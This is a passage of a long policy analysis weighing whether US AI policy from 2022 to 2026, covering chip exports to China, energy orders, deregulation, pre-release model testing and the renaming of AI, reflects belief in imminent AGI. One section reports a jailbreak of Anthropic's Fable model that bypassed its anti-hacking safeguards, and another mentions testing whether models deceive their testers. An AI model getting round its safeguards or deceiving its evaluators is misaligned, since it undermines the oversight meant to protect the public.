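Chipmaking equipment companies did better. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research hired lobbyist Bruce Mehlman's firm and sent letters to members of Congress and federal agencies, but they also cooperated with officials on narrower rules. One person familiar with the talks said this had let them go on doing "a ton of business in China". They still faced tighter rules in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but they kept much of their revenue.

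AGI belief can explain this difference as well as skilful lobbying can. A chip that reaches China this year can train a model this year, while a chip-making machine is useful only after a factory has installed it and learned to use it. An official who expected AGI within three or four years should therefore have cared more about finished chips than about tools, while one planning for a long contest should have cared at least as much about tools. But Washington's reluctance to fight with Japan and the Netherlands over equipment would have produced the same pattern, so the pattern is hard to use as evidence of AGI belief.

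Nvidia's losses were also smaller than they sound. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, helped by chips it designed to fit the rules, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. The controls limited Nvidia's growth, but it still had a business in China to defend. Nvidia lost again in January 2025, when Biden's officials issued the diffusion rule, which the company's head of government affairs called a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret".

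### The reversal in 2025

The Trump administration at first went further than Biden had. In 2025 it banned sales of the H20 to China, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rule. Within months it reversed the ban under a deal in which Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

By then Huang could take his case directly to the president. The Wire China reports that the administration had closed the National Security Council office that designed much of the policy, and that a few people in the White House and Commerce Department were making AI decisions. In August 2025 Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and "an old chip", which two analysts thought sounded much like Nvidia's private talking points. When asked whether Nvidia might sell China a cut-down version of its newest chip, he said he thought Huang was coming to see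 him about it.

This closely fits the lobbying explanation. Nvidia had access to Trump, he used the company's language, security staff had lost influence, and the relief came with a payment. However, AMD got the same terms without Huang's access to Trump, so either a rule for one company also covered its competitor or Huang's personal influence mattered less than it seemed.

The December 2025 decision on the H200, a much better chip, followed a similar course. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that it came after a summit between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

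According to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), Huang said under oath that the White House had asked Nvidia for $25 million towards Trump's new ballroom in October 2025, while the president was deciding on its sales to China. The article also reports that Nvidia paid, and that Trump approved the H200 two months later, after first asking for a 50% cut. YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026) found no agreement in the filings linking the gift to the approval. Both are small outlets. If the account is right, it shows that Nvidia was trying to please the president when he made the decision, but not that the money changed it.

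### Licences and deliveries in 2026

In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Under the conditions described in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers, and sellers had to check that their buyers weren't working for the military. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the government collected a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States on their way to China.

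The Bureau then approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, used his powers under export law to publish Nvidia's and AMD's applications in November 2026. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals took place over six months.

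Few of these chips reached mainland China, and the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July, even as Washington licensed more buyers. The first chips arrived in August under Chinese import licences, but according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

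Reuters reported that by November several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were in Hong Kong. Even if all ten buyers that Washington had approved received 10,000 each, the total would be 100,000 chips, about a ninth of the number it licensed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

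The low deliveries are weak evidence of what American officials believed, because China caused most of the shortfall. The 879,000 licences are better evidence of their motives.

Nvidia still didn't get everything it wanted. The US government continued to ban sales to China of the company's newer and more powerful Blackwell chips, although Trump had said in August 2025 that he might allow a version with 30% to 50% lower performance. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, calculated that even a version with half the performance would beat the H100, which has been banned from sale to China since 2022.

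In November 2026 Washington also tightened its rules on remote access. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use American chips without importing them. The new rule requires these data centres to get an American licence if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion in the following year.

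The table compares each decision with what Nvidia wanted and with what one would expect from officials who thought AGI was near and compute would decide who reached it first.

| Decision | Did it suit Nvidia? | Does it fit officials who thought AGI was near and compute decisive? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: ban on the A800 and H800 | No | Yes |
| January 2025: diffusion rule | No | Yes |
| May 2025: repeal of the diffusion rule | Yes | Poorly, though China stayed under tight controls |
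| August 2025: H20 sales for a 15% share | Yes | No |
| December 2025: H200 sales for 25% | Yes, within a volume limit | No |
| Through 2026: continued ban on Blackwell chips | No | Yes |
| November 2026: limits on remote access | No | Yes |

Nvidia's interests and belief in imminent AGI favor opposite decisions in every row, so these decisions can help separate the two motives. But the rows where Nvidia lost also fit fear of the Chinese military and Anthropic's lobbying, so they only weakly support the AGI explanation. The rows where Nvidia won are strong evidence that the belief wasn't determining policy at the time.

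### What selling the chips implies

A government that expects AGI within a few years, and thinks compute will decide who gets there, shouldn't license hundreds of thousands of good AI chips for its main rival. So the people who made the decision either didn't expect AGI soon, didn't think China's access to these chips mattered much, or cared more about something else.

There is direct evidence that some officials didn't expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports. Krishnan didn't make the final decision on chip sales, but if the president's own AI advisers thought AGI was distant, they are unlikely to have urged him to act on the belief that it was near.

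The administration said it was selling chips to China to keep the country dependent on American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said winning the race means that the world runs on the "American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software and models built on them. He argued that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for Washington to push China into making its own. This is close to what Khan and Flynn recommended in 2020, before Biden's officials decided that dependence wasn't enough.

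Selling chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology makes more sense if AGI is far away. Dependence builds slowly, as programmers get used to a company's tools and Chinese chipmakers lose orders that would have paid for better products. If AGI arrives in three years, China will have used the chips to train its models before its dependence has done America much good. An official who sincerely gives this reason for the sales is therefore probably assuming a longer contest, or doubts that a modest number of extra chips will change who gets to AGI first.

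The terms of the sale don't suit the plan very well, though. A government that wants Chinese companies to rely on American chips should want those chips to be cheap and plentiful, but Washington added 25% to the cost and limited the number, which makes Chinese chips more attractive. The charge looks more like payment for a political favour, and the limit looks like a concession to officials who wanted America to keep more computing power than China. Washington also kept licensing more buyers after Beijing, refusing to let China become dependent, began to block most deliveries. Officials may have hoped that Beijing would change its mind, or they may have wanted the licences for another reason.

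Trade talks are the most likely other reason for the chip-sales decisions. In May 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China after Beijing held back rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronics. It lifted the restriction in July, once Beijing had resumed some sales. That bargain didn't involve Nvidia, which suggests that the government was willing to trade export controls for other things even when Huang wasn't asking it to loosen them. The H200 decision came after a summit with Xi. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

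Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that the idea of keeping AI from China's army was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the chip controls are about economic competition. Ball had left the administration by then and was discussing the H20, a chip weaker than the H200. His remark still counts against both the military and the AGI explanations of Trump's policy, because someone who sees chips as a commercial matter can treat them as something to trade.

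Trump's officials may have expected AGI soon but wanted a trade deal more. This explanation is the hardest to rule out because it would have led to the same record of bargaining. But it becomes less plausible the more strongly officials expected AGI soon, so the bargaining suggests that those who made the decisions held that belief weakly, if at all.

### The case for selling if superintelligence is far off

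In February 2026, Brookings explicitly linked chip sales to forecasts of AI progress. It accepted Sullivan and Feldman's point that the right export controls depend on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off, and argued that the evidence favoured levelling off. In its view, scaling seemed "to have hit a wall", leading models had become hard to tell apart, and future gains would come from useful applications. It concluded that Trump was right to loosen the ban, because a strict one would shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market without delaying any decisive advance in AI.

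Later in 2026, AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and models now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results do not prove that superintelligence is near, but nobody can now justify selling the chips by saying that progress has stalled.

The article also argues, independently of the forecast, that controls had limited effect because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba built strong models despite them, and Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips. If that is right, the case for strict controls is weak even if superintelligence is close. But Technopolis News says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips that American law keeps out of China. If Chinese developers go to that much trouble to get these chips, a ban that stopped the leaks would probably slow them down.

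The Brookings article defended a decision Trump had already made, so it can't show why he made it. But it suggests a way to test whether forecasts were driving policy. If officials loosened the controls because they thought AI progress had stalled, learning that it hadn't should have led them to tighten the controls again.

Officials did tighten the chip export rules in November 2026, but the circumstances suggest a motive other than belief in near-term AGI. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal describing the rule as the latest sign of how the Huang affair was influencing policy. The Journal also called the rule "long-awaited", so officials had been working on it before the scandal and probably timed its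 release in response. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. This is unusual for a regulation in the Bureau's own field, and it fits a dispute in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had blamed the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed.

The announcement uses the new official name for AI, "super intelligence", but the rule's stated purpose is to close a loophole in the existing controls, and the announcement includes no forecast. The decision went against Nvidia days after the company lost the chief executive who could call the president, as one would expect if his access had helped it win earlier decisions.

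## Separating AGI belief from energy politics and deregulation

The lobbying explanation is about who gained from a decision, while the energy and deregulation explanations are about what the party in power already wanted. Republicans were promising more coal and gas, faster permits and fewer federal rules long before politicians talked about AGI, and AI then became a new argument for the same programme. If that is all that happened, the programme would look much the same without AI.

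One check is whether the party had promised or tried a measure earlier, for other reasons. This isn't enough by itself, because a new belief can make an old wish more urgent. The other check is whether the measure's details suit AI or the older aim in places where the two conflict. An administration that likes gas and wants to win an AI race will approve gas plants under either motive. How it treats a nearly finished wind farm next to a cluster of data centres is much more informative.

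### What AI needs from the power grid

The largest new AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, and their owners want it quickly because chips lose value while they sit unused. A data centre used only to train models can be almost anywhere with land and a grid connection, since no customers are waiting for its responses. The source of the power matters little as long as the supply is steady, and wind and solar need batteries or other power plants as backup to provide that.

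An official who expected AGI within a few years should therefore have wanted the power sources that companies could connect to the grid fastest. In 2025 those were often solar panels with batteries. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, expected solar and batteries to make up 81% of the generating capacity added to the grid that year, while buyers of new gas turbines faced waits of several years. Keeping open old coal plants that were about to close was also quick, because they were already connected. So the AGI explanation predicts support for both solar with batteries and these coal plants.

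### The energy emergency and the coal orders

Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He cited the demand for energy to "power the next generation of technology", a phrase that covers AI without naming it. The order defines energy as oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals, which leaves out wind and solar. On the same day he suspended new federal approvals for wind farms.

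In April 2025, Trump's order on the electric grid attributed a surge in demand partly to AI data centres, and his order on coal gave three departments 60 days to identify places where coal plants could power them. But most of the coal order was unrelated to data centres. It encouraged mining on federal land and told officials to look for customers abroad, which would not help power American data centres.

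Trump had also wanted to help coal long before AI needed much electricity. The 2016 Republican platform called coal "an abundant, clean, affordable, reliable domestic energy resource". In 2017 he ended Obama's pause on new federal coal leases, and his energy secretary, Rick Perry, asked regulators to make electricity markets pay more to plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, which in practice meant coal and nuclear plants. Perry argued that such plants would keep the lights on in storms and cold spells. The regulators rejected his proposal, and in 2018 officials drafted a plan to keep struggling plants open with emergency powers. In May 2025 the Energy Department used such a power to stop a Michigan coal plant from closing. So the policy hardly changed in eight years, but its supporters went from citing storms to citing AI.

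This is strong evidence that the coal policy didn't depend on AI, but it doesn't show that AI was irrelevant. After more than a decade of almost no growth, American electricity demand was rising, partly because of data centres. Someone with no fondness for coal could have wanted to keep old plants running for a few more years to meet this demand.

The administration's treatment of wind is much harder to explain as AI policy. In December 2025 the Interior Department suspended the leases of five offshore wind farms already under construction. One was a 2.6-gigawatt project off Virginia, the state with the largest concentration of data centres in the world, and it was months from delivering its first power. Officials said the turbines could interfere with military radar. That may have been a real concern, but the administration had been trying to stop wind projects since its first day, and Trump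 had attacked wind turbines for years before that. A court let work on the Virginia project resume the following month. An official who thought the next few years would decide the AI race should have been very reluctant to stop the project.

AI did affect the form of Trump's energy policy. At Davos in January 2025, he promised to use emergency powers to let companies build power plants beside their data centres and fuel them with whatever they wanted, a new idea that served AI companies well. But officials also used AI to promote what they were already doing. According to Akin (2025), a law firm's newsletter, Environmental Protection Agency head Lee Zeldin presented the AI Action Plan to data-centre companies and others by emphasising deregulation and faster permits, which were already his agency's priorities.

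### Biden's and Trump's orders on data centres

Biden and Trump each signed an order in 2025 to speed up data-centre construction. Biden signed his six days before leaving office, and Trump revoked it when he signed his own in July.

| | Biden, 14 January 2025 | Trump, 23 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres covered | Those built on federal land to develop the most advanced models | Large ones for any kind of AI work |
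| Deadline | Construction under way by the start of 2026 and full operation by the end of 2027 | No date for opening |
| Power | Enough new clean power to match the centre's use, including nuclear, wind and solar | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other steady sources |
| Other conditions | Labour standards, security requirements and some purchases of American-made chips | No comparable conditions |

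The row on power reflects each party's energy policy. An official who cared only about speed would have accepted a gas plant under Biden and a solar farm under Trump. Biden's party's commitments also explain his labour and chip conditions better than a race does.

The rest of Biden's order fits the AGI explanation better than Trump's does. Biden's officials singled out the data centres that train the most advanced models, set a date less than three years away, and required security measures, as someone who expected AGI around 2028 would. Trump's order would have made sense to someone who only wanted more data centres. But AI companies were saying publicly that they needed much larger data centres by about 2027, so officials who were only listening to industry could have chosen Biden's date too.

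### Removing Biden's AI rules

In July 2024 the Republican platform pledged to repeal Biden's AI order because it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Trump's first step in deregulating AI was to revoke the order on his first day in office, in a batch of 78 repeals, most of them unrelated to AI. This is consistent with partisan deregulation, and Trump would probably have revoked the order even if he had thought AGI was a century away.

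The revocation also saved AI developers little time. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), mostly gave tasks to federal agencies. Its main demand on AI developers was that those training the largest models tell the government about their training and share safety test results. It didn't require anyone to get permission or wait.

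Three days later Trump told his advisers to write an action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That is a belief in a large advantage from AI, but one that comes from having many users and companies and doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

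Several of the plan's recommendations help separate the motives. The plan encourages American companies to publish open models, whose weights anyone can download, including people in China. Somebody who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting lead should be wary of this, at least for the most advanced models. The plan also tells officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk, which would satisfy Republicans but wouldn't speed up the development of any model. But it also recommends research into controlling AI systems and federal testing of advanced models for national security risks, which a party that only wanted fewer rules would have had no reason to request.

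In July 2025 Trump also barred federal agencies from using AI models with ideological biases, according to the White House's list of his achievements. The order adds a requirement for companies that sell AI to the government. It is evidence for the partisan explanation, but it shows a party pursuing its cultural aims rather than a general dislike of rules.

### Blocking state laws

The administration's campaign against state AI laws is less typical of Republican policy. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. The Action Plan then recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

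Republicans have usually defended states' right to make their own laws, and several Republican governors opposed the ban. Company lobbying explains the campaign better than party tradition does, because AI companies did not want to comply with many different state laws. Belief in an AI race also explains it. The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by linking American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains".

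The Senate vote suggests that few senators accepted that argument. They had heard that the ban was necessary to beat China, and nearly all of them voted against it anyway. If many Republican senators had believed that AGI was close and that state laws could make America lose its lead, the vote should have been closer. But some of them may have objected to the ban's text for other reasons, such as its effect on child-safety laws.

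### Whether the race is a pretext

One argument against regulating AI is that rules could slow American companies in a race where a few months matter. This argument is much stronger for someone who expects AGI soon. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and new laws delay each American model by two months. The lead would shrink by a third. If AGI is three years away, American companies may not have time to regain that lead, but if AGI is fifteen years away, the delay hardly matters.

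People also argue against regulation without mentioning AGI. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That is a worry about business, and a politician could have said the same about the early internet. Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, gave another reason in an October 2026 interview quoted in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). He said that AI changes so quickly that fixed rules would soon be out of date and have unintended effects. Someone who expects rapid progress could sincerely say this, whether or not they care about beating China.

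Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the race has become an excuse. Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. The view depends on three assumptions, and Abiri rejects all of them:

- A country that moves faster gains a durable lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
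- Rules slow innovation down a lot. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that companies and investors often prefer them.
- Racing without safeguards makes the country safer overall. Abiri replies that it gives adversaries tools for propaganda and hacking, makes biological weapons easier to build, and could end with AGI that nobody can control.

Abiri concludes that the view survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

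The reply about durable leads matters most for the AGI explanation, since the AGI-imminence belief includes the expectation of a lasting lead. A believer could answer that today's narrow gaps prove little, because the first AGI might be able to improve itself and widen them. People can sincerely hold wrong beliefs, so the weakness of the case for deregulation is only slight evidence that officials don't believe it.

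Abiri's observation that the same reasoning predates modern AI is better evidence of a pretext. Technology companies had already told regulators that rules on social media and online platforms would help foreign competitors. People who use an argument against every rule probably don't depend on AGI forecasts to make it.

Someone who sincerely wants to win the AI race should also be willing to sacrifice other goals for it, including their own party's. The Trump administration often hasn't been. In September 2025 it put a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled foreign workers, a group that includes many AI researchers. It also obstructed wind farms and allowed companies to sell advanced chips to China. In each case it put another goal ahead of winning the race. This suggests that belief in the race was usually too weak to override other priorities, though it doesn't show that nobody in the government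 held that belief.

### Testing models before release

In 2026 the administration began doing things that a purely deregulatory government would not do. In May the Commerce Department announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, partly in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements with the centre to fit Trump's Action Plan. Tom's Hardware reported that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments.

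On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a broader review, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, officials develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out or help with cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order says that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

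Trump had rejected an earlier draft in May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the draft would have given the government 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Trump's dislike of slowing companies down clearly influenced the result, but he still chose to create a review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked 17 months earlier. It also describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting against cyberattacks.

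The best explanation for the policy change is probably that officials became worried about a specific danger. Anthropic's Mythos model was very good at finding weaknesses in software, and the CHRO Association, a group for personnel executives, attributes the change to the risks of such models and perhaps also to the approaching midterm elections. The order fits this explanation closely, since it provides for measuring models' cyber ability and directs agencies to repair their own systems. An official mainly concerned about AGI would also have wanted to know whether a model could do AI research by itself or deceive its testers. The published order does not call for testing either ability, though the Commerce centre may do so in its own tests.

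The government has been secretive about the reviews, which makes its motives harder to judge. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House about reports that someone had told the Commerce centre to stop publishing its findings (the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). An official said that the review framework was finished by 1 August, but the advocacy group Protect Democracy had to file a public-records request for the text (*Combined FOIA Requests* (2026)). Later that month a group of senators warned that the "black-box process" might push customers toward Chinese models, and asked for a law to replace it (the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). The senators cited competition with China to argue for a proper system of review, although others had cited it to argue against regulation.

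### The export order against Fable

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, his administration used a compulsory power against a single company. It directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly released version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't separate foreign nationals from other users.

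The government did not publish the directive. Anthropic said officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It later said the information came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak.

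The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests the Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but had never applied one so broadly.

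The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did so after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including actively looking for security problems and dealing with them. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide, while the government cleared Mythos only for American organisations. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a model pursues the goals its developers intend, but Lutnick seems to have meant something looser, so his use of the word is poor evidence that he was worried about AGI.

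Deregulation can't explain the directive, because it was one of the most intrusive things an American government had ever done to an AI developer. Critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities also supports this explanation, since the government left OpenAI alone. Dean Ball, who had helped to write the Action Plan, said he couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

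The way the dispute ended fits caution better. A government that wanted to hurt Anthropic had little reason to settle within three weeks in return for security promises, or to let American cybersecurity firms use Mythos before that. *AI:AM #3* (2026), a June episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, described miscommunication and panic in the White House. Its main guest, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the jailbreak did not prove the threat that officials claimed, but he also faulted Anthropic's handling of the politics. Officials may have reacted to a frightening report about a company they already disliked, in which case both motives played a part.

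The directive is weak evidence for the AGI explanation. Somebody who wanted America to reach AGI first might well keep the best models away from foreigners, as Biden's officials tried to do with model weights, but would not bar Anthropic's foreign researchers from their own company's models or cut off all customers, including Americans. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted in a social media post that Kahn reported that the directive would probably lead many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. Officials who saw the models as a hacking tool to contain quickly could more easily have overlooked those costs.

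### "Super intelligence"

The order of 29 September 2026 that made "super intelligence" the official name for AI doesn't show that the president thinks superintelligence in the technical sense is here or very near. It left the legal definition of AI unchanged, and the way Trump chose the name doesn't suggest a forecast. Stanciuc reports that Trump held a poll on his social network, Truth Social, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

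Trump's stated reason, which he gave to the United Nations, was that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had complained about the word in July 2025, when he launched the Action Plan, and said then that he wanted to change it. He had also already renamed a gulf and a lake. His dislike of the name was therefore at least 14 months old and didn't come from a new forecast.

Trump also had a political reason to rename AI. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The order followed a White House meeting with technology executives (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on the risks of AI.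 A government that wanted to reassure voters without passing new laws would find both the name and the accord useful.

The evidence for belief in AGI is weaker. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Trump called the new name "much more accurate" and said the technology might sometimes be "too super. We have to be a little bit careful with that". That suggests he is impressed by AI and somewhat uneasy about it, but not that he expects AGI by any particular date. The order gives his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition. A definition based on what a system can do, with duties for developers whose systems qualify, would be better evidence of belief than the name is.

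The change also makes official texts harder to use as evidence. Before September 2026, an official who wrote "superintelligence" in a policy paper was probably thinking of something beyond ordinary AI. Now an official may use the word only because the order requires it, and one who avoids it may be ignoring the order, since Giella found that some agencies still write "AI". Anyone who counts mentions of superintelligence in government documents has to stop at the end of September or read each passage to see what the writer meant. Alexandr Wang, by contrast, uses the word in its technical sense. His 2025 advertisement told Trump to win the AI war, and he now works at Meta, where he recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and that society must not hand itself over to AI.

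### A divided administration

The administration's decisions are easier to understand as the work of rival groups than as the result of one belief. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, which the Commerce Department had used for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October. David Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, feared that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. Michael works on defence and still opposes new rules, so concern about military power doesn't always lead to support for controls.

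Trump gave a new task force 120 days to reconcile the two groups. Kupor co-chairs it, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's new AI chief, is supposed to coordinate its work. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

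Kupor told Curi that everyone in the administration agrees that "we need to win". Bessent and Sacks could both believe that, and still disagree about reviews, without expecting AGI soon. Bessent could want reviews because a cyberattack on banks would be a disaster for the Treasury, and Sacks could oppose them because he distrusts regulation and thinks Anthropic uses fear to hold back competitors. Sacks has made that accusation against Anthropic, but Bessent's reasons are harder to establish because he has mostly worked for oversight in private.

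## Using budgets and staffing as evidence

Spending shows what a government will give up for a goal, because a dollar that goes to one agency can't go to another. A speech about winning the AI race requires almost no such sacrifice. When Congress raised funding for chip-control enforcement and AI standards for fiscal 2026, the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called budgets "a statement of priorities".

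Funding is evidence of motive only if someone had to give something up to provide it. A president can request money while expecting Congress to refuse, and an agency that collects more in fines than it costs to run is easy to support.

### What budgets can't show

Companies pay for most AI development. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railroad to come almost entirely from the private sector, whereas the government paid for nuclear weapons and space flight. An official who expected AGI in three years could see no need to add to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on data centres. A small federal budget for building AI is therefore weak evidence about whether officials expect AGI soon. Federal spending on work that companies won't pay for, such as catching chip smugglers, is more useful evidence.

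Budgets also lag behind events. The federal fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2023 was already two months old when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Biden's officials could first respond in their request for fiscal 2024, and Congress passed the relevant spending bill in March 2024, more than 15 months after the release. Stopgap laws can lengthen the wait. Fiscal 2027 began under one that keeps agencies at last year's rate until 11 December and bars new programmes unless Congress makes an exception, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds expects another stopgap to last until February or March.

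The US government publishes the total cost of its intelligence agencies but little detail, and these agencies would track Chinese AI developers and catch foreign spies inside American ones. Trump's June 2026 order also gave the National Security Agency a leading role in classified tests of new models. Someone relying on public budgets could therefore easily miss most of what a government worried about AGI was doing.

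Finally, Congress often doesn't grant what the president requests. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked for $303 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the House bill matched it, according to Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce Justice Science bill* (2025). The Senate committee proposed $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The bureau ended up with $235 million. Requests are therefore evidence about the president and appropriations are evidence about Congress, so someone who reads only the final figure would underestimate how much the administration wanted the money.

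### What each explanation would fund

An administration convinced that AGI was near should want to pay for five things, and its rivals' explanations predict some of them too:

- **Enforcement of chip controls.** Military competition predicts this equally well. Nvidia's lobbyists would not ask for it.
- **Security at AI companies**, so that foreign spies can't steal model weights. An official who wanted to protect any valuable American technology would pay for this as well.
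- **Government testing of the most advanced models.** Fear of AI-assisted hacking is enough to explain it, but a wish for fewer rules is not.
- **Tracking of foreign AI progress.** Military planners would want this for any important technology.
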